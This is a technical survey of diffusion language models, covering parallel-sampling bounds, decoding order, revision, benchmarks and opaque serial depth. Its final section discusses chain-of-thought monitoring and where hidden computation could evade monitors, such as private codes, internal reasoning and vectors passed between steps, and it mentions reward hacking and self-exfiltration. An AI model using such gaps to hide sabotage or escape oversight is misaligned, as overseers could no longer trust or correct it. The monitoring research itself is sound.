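Chen, Cong and Li (2025), in *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, found the exact error for random orders. Their formula compares the information each token gets from the text written before its step with the information it would get if the model wrote one token at a time. In the example with ten pairs, a token gets one bit if its partner is already there and none otherwise. With *j* tokens written, the average is *j*/19 bits. If the model then writes the last ten tokens together, each gets 10/19 bits on average, while writing them singly would give 10/19, 11/19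 and so on up to 19/19. Adding up the shortfalls gives the error for any schedule:

| Steps | Tokens per step | Average error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing the best schedule requires knowing how the information grows, and Chen and colleagues prove that a sampler cannot always learn this in few steps. They consider error-correcting codes in which any *k* tokens look completely random but together determine all the others. Until it has written *k* tokens, the sampler gets the same predictions as for pure noise, where it could safely write everything at once. If it writes many tokens in a step that passes *k*, they will almost certainly violate the code. A sampler that works for every such code and for pure noise therefore needs at least a linear number of steps, even if it adapts to what it has written. But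 when the text's total correlation is small, a number of steps proportional to that correlation times log *n* is enough.

The order of filling can save far more than the size of the steps. Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling*, determine the smallest number of steps that any deterministic rule needs, including rules that choose the next positions based on the tokens so far. For a small fixed error, up to constant factors:

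| Kind of text, of length *n* | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| binary chain in which each token depends on its neighbours and the influence fades with distance | log log *n* |
| running total of coin flips | log *n* |
| random string with equally many zeros and ones | (log *n*)² |
| random ordering of *n* items | *n* |

Parallel sampling saves steps when each token in a chain depends directly only on its neighbours. Once the middle token is in place, the two halves are independent, so the model can fill the middle of each half at the same time, then repeat this within the smaller segments. This takes 10 steps for 1,023 tokens and causes no error. A random ordering of *n* items lacks this structure, because any two positions filled together might receive the same item. If half a bit of error is allowed, the best rule still takes about 0.75*n* steps, for example by filling the first half of the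 positions two at a time and the rest singly. Wen and colleagues show that these lower bounds also hold for imperfect networks. With two pretrained models, they found that filling widely spaced positions first gave real text a higher likelihood in five steps than random order did in eight.

All these bounds assume that the model writes only the text itself, and they can change completely if it also has scratch space. To produce a random ordering, for instance, a model could first write a long random number next to each position, then fill in the rank of every number in one step. Ties are rare, and the numbers determine the ranks, so sampling all the ranks at once causes no error.

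The same method avoids the linear bound for hidden Markov models. The model first draws, for every position, a random table that lists the next hidden state for each current state. It then combines the tables in pairs, as it would permutations. After about log *L* steps, it has every hidden state and can draw all the visible tokens at once. Both examples are instances of the theorem by Jiang and colleagues that a model with enough positions can sample from any circuit in as many rounds as the circuit has layers. The bound by Feng and colleagues therefore applies to writing text directly in random order, but not to diffusion models that choose their order and write intermediate results.

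### What confidence scores leave out

Most released models choose which positions to fill by confidence scores, which cannot be used to tell which tokens depend on each other. If two blanks must read AA or BB, and both are equally likely, each blank has the same probabilities as an independent coin flip between A and B. A rule that uses only the probabilities at each blank therefore treats both cases alike. Webb and colleagues prove this for any group with at least two uncertain positions, and for entropy as well as confidence.

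Filling positions in parallel causes no error when each has only one possible token, because total correlation cannot exceed the sum of the individual entropies. This is why the parallel merging of permutations works, since the draft determines every product and each product therefore has zero entropy. A decoder that fills only near-certain positions keeps the error small, but it must fill fewer positions per step where several tokens are plausible.

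To measure the effect, Webb and colleagues trained a model on synthetic texts. Each text contains nine digits, a list of commands that move a reading head or add the current digit to a total, and the final total. With confidence-based remasking, the model's outputs were 100% correct, but its token frequencies differed from those of the training data by 29 times the amount expected from chance. When the same model wrote all the digits together, then the commands one by one, and the answer last, the difference was indistinguishable from chance. The distorted frequencies may be harmless to someone who needs only one correct solution, but they matter if people use repeated samples to estimate how often a model would do something.

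Remasking repairs some of these errors. If only one pair is wrong and reads AB, blanking either token leaves a valid context, and the network can fill in the right partner. If two pairs are wrong, blanking any one token still leaves an impossible text. The exact probabilities are then undefined, and standard masked training never includes such a case because it only hides parts of valid texts. A real network might still repair each pair separately, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

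### Why a perfect denoiser gains nothing from extra steps

The claim that diffusion cannot do serial reasoning starts from a theorem in *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (Liu, 2025). The theorem concerns continuous diffusion, which adds random noise to a vector instead of hiding tokens. The network receives the input text and a noisy vector *x* that represents the answer, and returns the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density at *x*.

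The reason is easiest to see for a problem with a single correct answer *a*. At noise level σ, the noisy vector is √(1 − σ²) · *a* plus random noise of size σ. The exact score *f* is then

$$f = -\frac{x - \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\, a}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{x + \sigma^2 f}{\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}}$$

One run of the network therefore already gives the answer, and all further steps only move *x* towards it.

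Liu's theorem also covers models that give the correct answer only somewhat more often than any other. With an exact score, the output distribution after *T* steps differs from the true one by at most a constant times *d*(log *T*)³/*T*, where *d* is the length of the vector. This bound does not depend on input length, so some fixed *T* is enough for every input, and a fixed number of passes through a TC0 network still has constant depth. Running many copies with fixed random seeds and taking a majority vote removes the randomness. Some choice of seeds works for all inputs of a given length, although finding it may take exponential time.

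So such a model can solve only problems in TC0, even with infinitely many steps. Equivalently, no constant-depth denoiser can be perfect for a problem outside TC0. The theorem does not cover imperfect denoisers trained on such a problem.

An arbitrary network can do far more in the same sampling process. Liu shows this with a counter machine, a simple computer that stores whole numbers in registers and can add one, subtract one, test for zero and jump to another instruction. Counter machines can simulate any Turing machine. In Liu's construction, the noisy vector is the position of a ball. Some coordinates hold the registers, one holds the number of the current instruction, and one gives the ball's paths room to pass each other.

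The network's output pushes the ball along grooves. For the instruction "if register 1 is zero, add one to register 2 and go to line 23, otherwise go to line 33", a groove leads from each position where register 1 is zero to the matching position at line 23, and grooves from the other positions lead to line 33. A sideways force keeps the noise from knocking the ball out of its groove, and widening the grooves makes an escape as unlikely as desired. The network is not removing noise from anything, so it never converges, and the ball can keep computing for as long as the sampler runs.

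In a companion essay, Liu calls the result "half-irrelevant for practice" because real networks are neither perfect nor built as computers. Liu still expects them to behave more like the perfect case and converge in a constant number of steps.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) made this expectation part of a broader claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that progress on many important machine learning problems requires longer chains of consecutive steps, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, and suggest that simulating colliding particles, making long sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are examples. As evidence, they cite results in which longer reasoning chains beat majority voting over shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. They acknowledge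 that their arguments concern the worst case, and that most instances people meet in practice may be easier.

They also extend the theorem to networks that are good but not perfect. The conclusion still holds if there is a fixed *T* for which

$$c\left(\frac{d\,(\log T)^3}{T} + \varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt{\log T}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

where ε_score is the network's average error and *d* now measures how many dimensions the set of solutions really has. More steps shrink the first term but slowly increase the second.

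Liu and colleagues' conclusion that diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems is broader than their theorem supports. The theorem does not apply if the network's error is too large, or if *d* grows quickly with the input, as it may when a model writes out all its intermediate results along with the answer. For models that work directly with tokens, they only conjectured a limit of TC0, regardless of what the network computes. Zhou and colleagues' theorem contradicts that conjecture unless TC0 = NC1, since a uniform diffusion model can solve the permutation word problem by repeatedly rewriting a single token.

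The experimental support is mainly that results stop improving as steps are added. Liu and colleagues cite work in which image quality stopped improving at 300 steps and depth estimates from photographs were about as good with 5 steps as with 100. For text, they report that a 2021 diffusion model had similar perplexity with 32 and 1,024 steps, though Liu gives 10 and 1,024 for the same study. But these tasks don't obviously need long computations, and Feng and colleagues predict that perplexity will plateau early even when whole texts are still full of errors.

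Sudoku is a better test, and it suggests that order matters. Liu cites an experiment in which a diffusion model that denoised all digits together solved easy puzzles but failed on hard ones. The model did best when it denoised one digit at a time, so extra steps helped on hard puzzles when each step could build on digits already settled.

### Which assumptions real decoders drop

Svete and Sabharwal prove a similar collapse for masked diffusion, and their assumptions show how to avoid it. They assume that the model picks the blanks to fill uniformly at random and that its network predicts every blank perfectly from every possible draft. One possible draft is the input followed only by blanks, so the network must be able to give the final answer in a single pass. This limits the model to AC0 at fixed precision.

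Perfect prediction would be enough for this argument even if the model chose the order, but a random order makes perfect prediction necessary. In the list of 1,024 permutations, the final product combines two earlier results. If the model fills one blank at a time in random order, it fills in the final product after both of them only a third of the time. To be reliably right, the network would need to predict that product from almost any draft, including an empty one.

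A decoder that chooses its order doesn't need this ability, because it can leave the final product for last. The network then has to be right only about drafts that occur during decoding, and in each of these the next results are easy to compute. It never has to guess the answer from the input alone, so it doesn't matter if it would do that badly.

Confidence-based decoders, including those of LLaDA and Nemotron Diffusion, don't fill in blanks in the random order that the proofs assume, and perfect prediction is unattainable for hard problems anyway. Standard training rewards a network for predicting every blank from every draft, but a network that cannot compute the final product does best by spreading its probability over the 120 possible orders of the cups. Its confidence in the answer is then below 1%, while its confidence in a product of two neighbours can be close to 100%, so the decoder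 leaves the answer until later without needing a separate planner. This only works if the network's confidence reflects what it can compute. If the network is confident in a wrong answer, the decoder will write it too early, and plain masked diffusion can't change it afterwards.

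## Experiments on how trained diffusion models use their steps

Trained diffusion models can solve puzzles by leaving the hard parts until later, which the proofs show is possible. On mathematics and code, however, they write mostly from left to right, and they lose accuracy if the decoder makes them write a fixed number of tokens in every step. Nearly all the experiments use a number of steps roughly proportional to the length of the text, so they don't test the main theoretical advantage of diffusion, which is solving in log *n* steps what takes a chain of thought *n* tokens.

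### Puzzles where order matters

In Sudoku, some cells follow directly from the given digits, while others can be worked out only after their neighbours are filled. In *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared small models on Sudoku. They trained the model in the last row of the table and took the other results from earlier work by Kim and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training puzzles | Accuracy |
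|---|---|---|---|
| autoregressive, no information about order | 42 million | 1.8 million | 9.7% |
| autoregressive, trained with a good order | 42 million | 1.8 million | 87.2% |
| masked diffusion, standard decoding | 6 million | 1.8 million | 6.9% |
| masked diffusion, highest probability first | 6 million | 1.8 million | 18.5% |
| masked diffusion, largest margin first | 6 million | 1.8 million | 89.5% |
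| masked diffusion with remasking | 1.2 million | 100 | 99.3% |

Plain diffusion does best when it first fills the cells where the most likely digit is furthest ahead of the second most likely. With this rule, it slightly beats an autoregressive model seven times its size, but both kinds of model fail without a good order. Yang and colleagues also prove that choosing the order freely adds no computing power when a model writes one token per step, because a left-to-right model with the same kind of network and a few extra layers can do the same computation by writing each token's position along with the token. A good order helps because it makes each step easier to compute and to learn.

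The model in the last row can erase a failed guess and try another digit. It needed only 100 puzzles, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its simpler steps. Remasking may not account for the whole improvement, because training also taught the model directly which cell to fill next, while the plain diffusion models had to rely on their confidence.

In a second task, the models had to remove as few links as possible from a network so that no route led from one given point to another. A diffusion model that could insert, delete and remask tokens was 99.9% accurate on networks of ten points. An autoregressive model's accuracy fell from 90% on networks of four points to 0.3% on networks of six. It had to write every edit as an operation, a position and a token, and work out the current network from that list. This shows the value of a draft that a model can edit in place, but an autoregressive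 model that regularly wrote out the whole network might do much better than the one tested.

Yang and colleagues also trained a model with about 200 parameters to compute parity. The model looks at the first two bits, deletes any zeros or a pair of ones, and repeats. After training only on strings of two bits, it was 100% accurate at every length tested. But the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, so the model learned a serial method rather than the one that takes log *n* steps.

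Parity is one of the simplest formal languages, and Svete and Sabharwal wrote in 2025 that too few researchers had trained diffusion models on such languages to test their theorems. The 2026 experiment by Webb and colleagues comes close to such a test because it involves a changing state, a total to which a reading head adds digits. But their model took 24 steps for 25 tokens, and all the texts had the same length. The model also generated the digits and commands as well as the total, so it could write part of the total first and choose the rest to match. A direct test would give the model a list of permutations, vary the list's length, and measure whether the number of steps needed grows like log *n* or like *n*.

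### Accuracy with fewer steps

*Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy falls when a model writes more tokens per step. It tests LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch, and Dream-7B, which was initialized from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B, each with about 1,024 output positions. The benchmarks are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH-500 (competition math problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

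| Tokens per step | Steps | GSM8K, LLaDA | GSM8K, Dream | MATH-500, LLaDA | MATH-500, Dream | GPQA, LLaDA | GPQA, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 66.5% | 68.9% | 30.4% | 35.0% | 20.8% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 512 | 62.0% | 58.5% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 336 | 54.4% | 49.4% | 20.6% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 256 | 46.4% | 35.0% | 17.8% | 8.8% | not reported | not reported |

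At four tokens per step, Dream keeps about half of its accuracy on GSM8K but only a quarter on MATH-500. The larger drop on MATH-500 could mean that harder problems need more serial work, but it could also occur because longer solutions have more places where two tokens drawn independently can clash. The GPQA scores suggest a third cause, which is that the model often gave no usable answer. This is probably why it scored 6%, when random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

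Much of the loss disappears when the decoder can choose how many tokens to write in each step. Oved and Wolf (2026), in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, tested several such decoders on LLaDA-8B with 256 output positions, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. One of the decoders, Fast-dLLM, writes every token whose probability exceeds 90%. Oved and Wolf's own method also checks how writing one token would change the model's confidence in the others.

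| Task | One token per step (256 steps) | Fast-dLLM | Oved and Wolf's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.9% | 78.2% in 79 steps | 76.3% in 40 steps |
| MATH | 33.8% | 33.4% in 97 steps | 31.2% in 48 steps |
| HumanEval | 41.5% | 42.7% in 79 steps | 39.0% in 40 steps |
| MBPP | 30.0% | 30.2% in 71 steps | 29.0% in 32 steps |

Cutting the number of steps by a factor of about three therefore barely lowers accuracy if the decoder writes only tokens that the model predicts with high confidence. Dividing the 256 positions by the number of steps can overstate how many tokens are written per step, because the positions include any left over after the answer ends. For instance, the newer LLaDA-1.5 finished MBPP answers in 42 steps with Fast-dLLM, which gives six positions per step. But Oved and Wolf report 14.1 tokens per second and 4.49 seconds per answer, so an answer had only about 63 tokens,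 or 1.5 per step. On GSM8K, the same calculation for LLaDA-8B gives about three tokens per step, so the decoder does write several answer tokens at once there.

Decoders like Fast-dLLM often run out of high-confidence tokens. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculative Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, found that low confidence limited parallel decoding in over 80% of steps. The decoder often wrote only one to three tokens in a step, though it could have filled a block of 32 positions at once. The right token was frequently among the model's top three candidates, so the researchers had the model draft several continuations and check them together in one pass. This raised the average from 2.6 to 4.3 tokens per step and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

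These results are weak evidence about problems that need long serial computations. A GSM8K problem takes only a few consecutive calculations, far fewer than 79 steps, so a shortage of serial steps is unlikely to explain the losses at a fixed four tokens per step. More likely, the decoder wrote tokens before the model could predict them. To test whether serial depth is the limit, researchers would need to run the model on problems that require a known number of consecutive operations, using fewer steps than that number.

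### Why decoding drifts from left to right

A masked diffusion model could write the end of a solution first, but it rarely does. Li and colleagues measured the share of tokens that went into the leftmost remaining blank when the decoder wrote the most confident tokens first. The share was 0.73 for LLaDA and 0.92 for Dream, where 1 means strict left-to-right order. LLaDA wrote in blocks from left to right, which explains little of its share, because filling blocks of 32 tokens in random order would give only about 0.13. Fast-dLLM, a faster decoding method, raised the shares to 0.87 for LLaDA and 0.94 for Dream, so its speedup came mainly from writing left to right more quickly.

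Forcing models to generate tokens in a random order made accuracy collapse, but this alone doesn't prove that reasoning has to go from left to right. A random order also separates tokens from the context that would make them predictable, which would lower accuracy even on a problem with many independent parts.

Li and colleagues attribute the drift to the training data. In both web text and written-out mathematical reasoning, earlier passages make later ones much easier to predict, and in the mathematical reasoning this effect grows as a solution continues. Fine-tuning on long chains of thought raised LLaDA's share from 0.73 to 0.81 and Dream's from 0.92 to 0.93. Dream's high starting value may also come from Qwen, the autoregressive model it was initialized from.

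To test this explanation, they trained both models on examples that each contain three separate solutions to the same problem and a summary that gives the final answer. The decoder works on all three solutions at once. They trained other copies on the same solutions in sequential form for comparison. On GSM8K with 256 steps, Dream scored 60.9% after the parallel training and 46.5% after the sequential training. With 1,024 steps, the scores were 83.6% and 78.0%.

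Most of the improvement came from the training data, not the decoder. With ordinary confidence-based decoding, the Dream model trained on parallel solutions still scored 57.4% in 256 steps, and in 1,024 steps it did slightly better than with the parallel decoder (85.1%). The method is like asking three people the same question and comparing their answers. It uses parallel hardware well but doesn't shorten the longest chain of reasoning within each solution, whereas merging permutations in pairs does.

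### Whether free order helps

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, argue that letting diffusion models generate tokens in any order ("free order") can harm reasoning. They tested LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on mathematics and code, with 256 tokens in 256 steps and blocks of 32. On a single attempt, confidence-based order often matched or beat left-to-right order. But with many attempts at each problem, the models solved more problems in left-to-right order. After 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only with left-to-right order and 0.6% only with free order.

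Ni and colleagues attribute this to the words that a model postpones when it can decode in any order. Words like "therefore" and "since" often decide which direction an argument takes, so the model's predictions for them are uncertain. A left-to-right decoder has to choose one before it can go on, and different choices lead to different solutions. A confidence-based decoder fills in the easier text on both sides first, and by then usually only one word fits the gap. In support of this, they found that the model's predictions for these words were much less uncertain when it filled them in later.

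Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, instead blame how the decoder chooses which token to keep. The usual rule draws a token for every blank, keeps only the one with the highest probability, and discards the rest. An unusual token is kept only if it has a higher probability than the tokens drawn at all the other blanks. In an extreme example, 128 blanks have the same 20 possible tokens, and the most likely token has a probability of 10% at each blank. An ordinary draw gives one of the other tokens 90% of the time. Under the usual rule, the first token kept is one of the others only if none of the 128 draws gives the most likely token, which happens about once in 700,000 tries.

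Jeon and colleagues compared this rule with one that picks the blank where the model is most confident and then draws a token there. Both rules fill easy positions first, but the second doesn't filter out unusual tokens. At a high sampling temperature, LLaDA wrote a token other than its top choice about 37% of the time under the second rule and about 1% under the first. With the second rule, free order solved about as many problems over 64 attempts as left-to-right order did.

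Changing the filtering removed the gap even though uncertain words could still wait, which is strong evidence that the filtering caused most of the loss. The filtering could also explain why larger blocks solve fewer problems over many attempts, a result that Ni and colleagues use to support their own explanation. In a larger block, the filter chooses which tokens to keep from more blanks, so it becomes stricter.

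Free order can do slightly better than left-to-right order if the decoder uses it to explore. Jeon and colleagues had LLaDA write its first token at the position where it was most uncertain and then continue as before. Of the HumanEval problems it failed on the first attempt, it solved 69.7% within 64 attempts, compared with 54.5% with left-to-right order. On GSM8K the difference was only one point. Using these samples for reinforcement learning improved final accuracy by 0.6 to 3.6 points across three training methods and four benchmarks. They report the best checkpoint of each training run, which may somewhat inflate the scores for both orders.

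### What revision adds

The clearest evidence that revision helps on ordinary reasoning tasks comes from Lookahead Editing, the method that lets a masked model rewrite a proposal before committing to it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each of two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, twice with the same data and training settings, once as a standard masked diffusion model and once with Lookahead Editing.

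| Benchmark | 7B, standard | 7B, Lookahead Editing | 8B, standard | 8B, Lookahead Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% | 40.0% |
| GPQA | 22.7% | 33.8% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| HumanEval | 62.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| HumanEval+ | 59.8% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| MBPP | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
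| MBPP+ | 55.0% | 64.0% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Average | 45.4% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 68.5% |

The average gains are 11.4 and 7.7 points. The AIME gains are less certain than they look, because each test has 30 problems and 16.7 points is only five of them.

The 8B scores in the table come from a model that makes two lookahead updates before committing tokens. Without those updates, the model still makes one proposal and corrects it once before committing tokens, and it scored 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 81.7% on HumanEval+, well above standard fine-tuning. More than half of the improvement on these two benchmarks therefore doesn't depend on repeated rewriting. Some of it may come from training on drafts that contain real mistakes, whereas standard masked training uses only correct text with gaps.

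The two extra updates raised AIME accuracy from 33.3% to 40.0%, but cut the speed from 44 to 16 tokens per second. With three or four updates, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell considerably. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to errors building up in the proposal. Their proof about revision relies on far more than four rounds.

### Comparisons with autoregressive models

Early diffusion models do worse than autoregressive models of similar size, even at one token per step. In *Beyond Fully Random Masking* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scores 89.9% on GSM8K and 74.0% on MATH-500. Dream, which started from Qwen2.5-7B, scores 69.4% and 38.9%, and LLaDA scores 81.5% and 38.3%. Further fine-tuning raised Dream to 83.5% and 48.3%, so its original training accounts for part of the gap, but it is hard to tell how much comes from diffusion itself.

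The starting model also has a large effect on scores. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, standard masked fine-tuning on the same data gave an average score of 45.4% starting from Qwen2.5-7B and 60.8% starting from Qwen3-8B. That difference is larger than the gain from Lookahead Editing at either size, so a comparison between diffusion models built from different starting models may mostly reflect the starting models. Scores also depend on test conditions. At one token per step, LLaDA scores 66.5% on GSM8K in one of these papers, 77.9% in another and 81.5% in a third.

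Diffusion models do worst as agents, which must take many actions in a row and respond to what happens. In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four diffusion models on simulated household tasks, science experiments and navigation, with up to 30 turns per task. They also tested how well the models call software tools.

| Model | Kind | Simulated tasks | Tool calls, overall | Tool calls over several turns |
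|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | autoregressive | 45.0% | 57.8% | 12.5% |
| Ministral-8B | autoregressive | 31.8% | 39.5% | 4.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 7.5% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 3.4% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | diffusion | 3.1% | 15.0% | 0% |
| dLLM-Var 8B | diffusion | 2.0% | 28.0% | 0% |

The diffusion models often repeated an action that had just failed, and most of them frequently wrote tool calls with broken syntax. Even their low tool-calling scores can overstate their ability. Fast-dLLM v2 scored 15.0%, mostly from questions where the right response was to call no tool, because the benchmark counted its faulty calls as no call.

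Lu and colleagues blame parallel decoding, which they think weakens the dependence of later tokens on earlier ones. Changing the decoding rule raised Fast-dLLM v2 from 3.3% to 10.4% on the household tasks, but Qwen3-8B scored 76.1%, so the decoding rule explains only a small part of the gap. Automatically repairing the tool calls didn't close the gap either, since only 14% of the repaired outputs were correct. The models also differ in their training data and in how much they were trained on tool use and long conversations. To isolate the effect of diffusion, researchers would have to train the same starting model as both a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same agent data.

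The four models are also weak by current standards, so the agent results don't show that diffusion models in general make poor agents. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmarks, Dream averages 35.3%, while LLaDA 2.1, a newer and larger model that can edit its own tokens, averages 67.9%. In the agent tests, Lu and colleagues also found that the four models were useful for summarising an agent's memory and choosing tools while an autoregressive model did the planning.

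### Why training may miss the constructions

The constructions in the proofs need a network that writes useful intermediate results in the right order. As *MetaState* (2026) explains, standard masked training picks one random stage of the process for each example and scores the network only on the tokens hidden at that stage. It therefore doesn't reward the network for writing something at step three that makes step eight easier. If the training examples contain only lists of permutations and their final products, training also doesn't reward writing the products of pairs, because those tokens never appear in the data.

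Random hiding can also make a relationship between tokens hard to notice. *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies masked training on *k*-parity, in which the last token of a random bit string gives the parity of *k* particular bits. An example reveals this relationship only if exactly one of the *k* + 1 tokens involved is hidden. If two or more are hidden, each looks like a coin flip, and if none are, there is nothing to predict. When the share of hidden tokens varies evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of a useful example is

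$$\int_0^1 (k+1)\,t\,(1-t)^k\,dt = \frac{1}{k+2}$$

For 20 bits, about 4.5% of training examples are useful. Fixing the masking rate at about one token in 21 would raise this to 38%. An autoregressive model has all 20 bits as input whenever it predicts the last token, so every example is useful. Either way, the network still has to learn which bits matter.

Finding a good order is a separate problem. Svete and Sabharwal's planner has to use division and remainders to locate its operands. They cite work suggesting that transformers have trouble learning such functions because a small change in the input can change the whole answer. In Yang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, the model quickly learned which digits to write but took longer to learn which cell to fill next, even though it was trained directly on the order.

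Reinforcement learning could help because it rewards the model for the final answer, and so for all the steps that led to it. Ni and colleagues simplified this training by having the model write strictly from left to right, and reached 89.1% on GSM8K with LLaDA. This improves the model's reasoning but gives it no practice in choosing what order to write in, which the fast parallel constructions require.

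## Calculating how much computation fits between readable states

A model's architecture limits how many operations it can run in sequence before it has to output something readable. This limit doesn't depend on training, so researchers can calculate it from the design alone. For ordinary transformers, published estimates range from about two thousand to about twenty thousand elementary operations in a row. DiffusionGemma's limit is about the same as its autoregressive counterpart's if the vectors it passes between denoising steps count as readable, and almost 29 times as high if they don't.

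### Why long reasoning has to be written down

An autoregressive transformer with *L* layers cannot run more than *L* layers in a row without writing a token, because information gets back to the first layer only as text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety argument on this limit. The most serious things an AI agent might do, such as sabotaging a project or secretly copying itself to another computer, probably take a lot of planning. If a plan needs more consecutive steps than one pass provides, some of it has to go through the chain of thought, where a person or an automated monitor can look for it.

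This argument makes three assumptions. The first is that text is the only route from late layers back to early ones, which is false for models that feed their own vectors back in. The second is that the harmful task needs more consecutive steps than the network can perform in one pass, and fewer tasks will as models get better at reasoning within a pass. The third is that the tokens mean what they seem to mean. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually will, because models learn from human text to use words as people do, but a model could in principle develop a private code.

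Even if all of this holds, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could write out the harmless parts of a plan and work out the incriminating part internally. Models also often write down reasoning they could have done internally. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, for instance, but Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this writing is necessary and how much is habit. A model could more easily stop writing down reasoning that it writes only out of habit.

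### Where unread computation can sit

Someone who reads only the finished text can miss computation in four places:

- Inside a forward pass, where the network works with vectors that people cannot read directly.
- At padding positions, such as filler tokens. The unfilled blanks of a masked diffusion model serve the same purpose, because the network computes vectors there too.
- In tokens that the model later overwrites.
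- In vectors that the model passes from the end of one step to the start of the next.

Theorems about padded transformers show that padding adds parallel computation but no consecutive steps. Overwritten tokens can carry a long chain of reasoning, but anyone who saves every draft can read them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. The model wrote a 3, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Vectors passed between steps can also carry a long chain, but saving them helps only if somebody can interpret them.

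| Kind of model | Inside a pass | Padding positions | Overwritten tokens | Vectors between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoregressive | yes | yes | no | no |
| looped | yes, over several loops | yes | no | no |
| continuous thought | yes | yes | no | yes |
| plain masked diffusion | yes | yes | no | no |
| masked diffusion with remasking or revision | yes | yes | yes | no |
| uniform diffusion | yes | yes | yes | no |
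| DiffusionGemma | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A continuous-thought model is an autoregressive model that feeds its last vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. In ordinary autoregressive models, stored vectors from earlier passes can feed only into higher layers. But some looped transformers share stored vectors between loops, so an early loop at one token can use the result of a late loop at the previous token. The chain of computation can then grow with the length of the text.

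Developers pass vectors between denoising steps because choosing a token discards information. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns two tokens probabilities of 49% and 51% at one position, and 20% and 80% at another. If the model chooses the second token both times, the next step receives no information about which choice was close. Their method, loopholing, adds the network's last vector at each position to the next step's input. On a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, this raised accuracy from 45% to 56.3%. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such methods as common in diffusion models that work with tokens.

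In training, Jo and colleagues run the network twice on the same draft and let the second run use the vectors from the first. They adjust the weights only through the second run, so training does not directly optimize the first run to produce vectors that help the second. This weakens the training pressure toward a private code, but information can still pass through the vectors as well as the draft at every step.

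### Opaque serial depth

To compare these designs, researchers need a unit that does not depend on what a developer calls a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth, but with gates that work on whole numbers stored in the network instead of single bits. A gate may combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. It may also apply a function to one number, if the function consists of smooth pieces. The depth of a network *f* is then

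$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \, \max_{P} \, \mathrm{length}(P)$$

where *C* stands for any circuit that computes *f*, and *P* for any path through that circuit from input to output. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights in the network. Without this restriction, a gigantic table that lists the answer to every possible input would make almost any network look shallow.

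The next step is to decide which states of the computation people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of computation between one readable state and the next. Writing a longer chain of thought barely changes this depth, because the count starts again at each token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

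1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces a negative result with zero. This takes 2 levels.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 level), adds the products in pairs (2 levels), and replaces a negative total with zero (1 level). This takes 4 levels.
3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 level) and adds the products (2 levels). This takes 3 levels.

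The total is 9. Units in the same layer work in parallel, so adding more of them deepens the network only because the next layer has more numbers to add. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* levels.

The depth of 9 is an upper bound, since another circuit might compute the same function in fewer levels. This network computes a piecewise linear function from one number to another, and the definition allows such a function as a single gate, so the true depth is 1. Large networks have no such obvious shortcut, but finding their shallowest circuits is intractable, so all the published depths are upper bounds.

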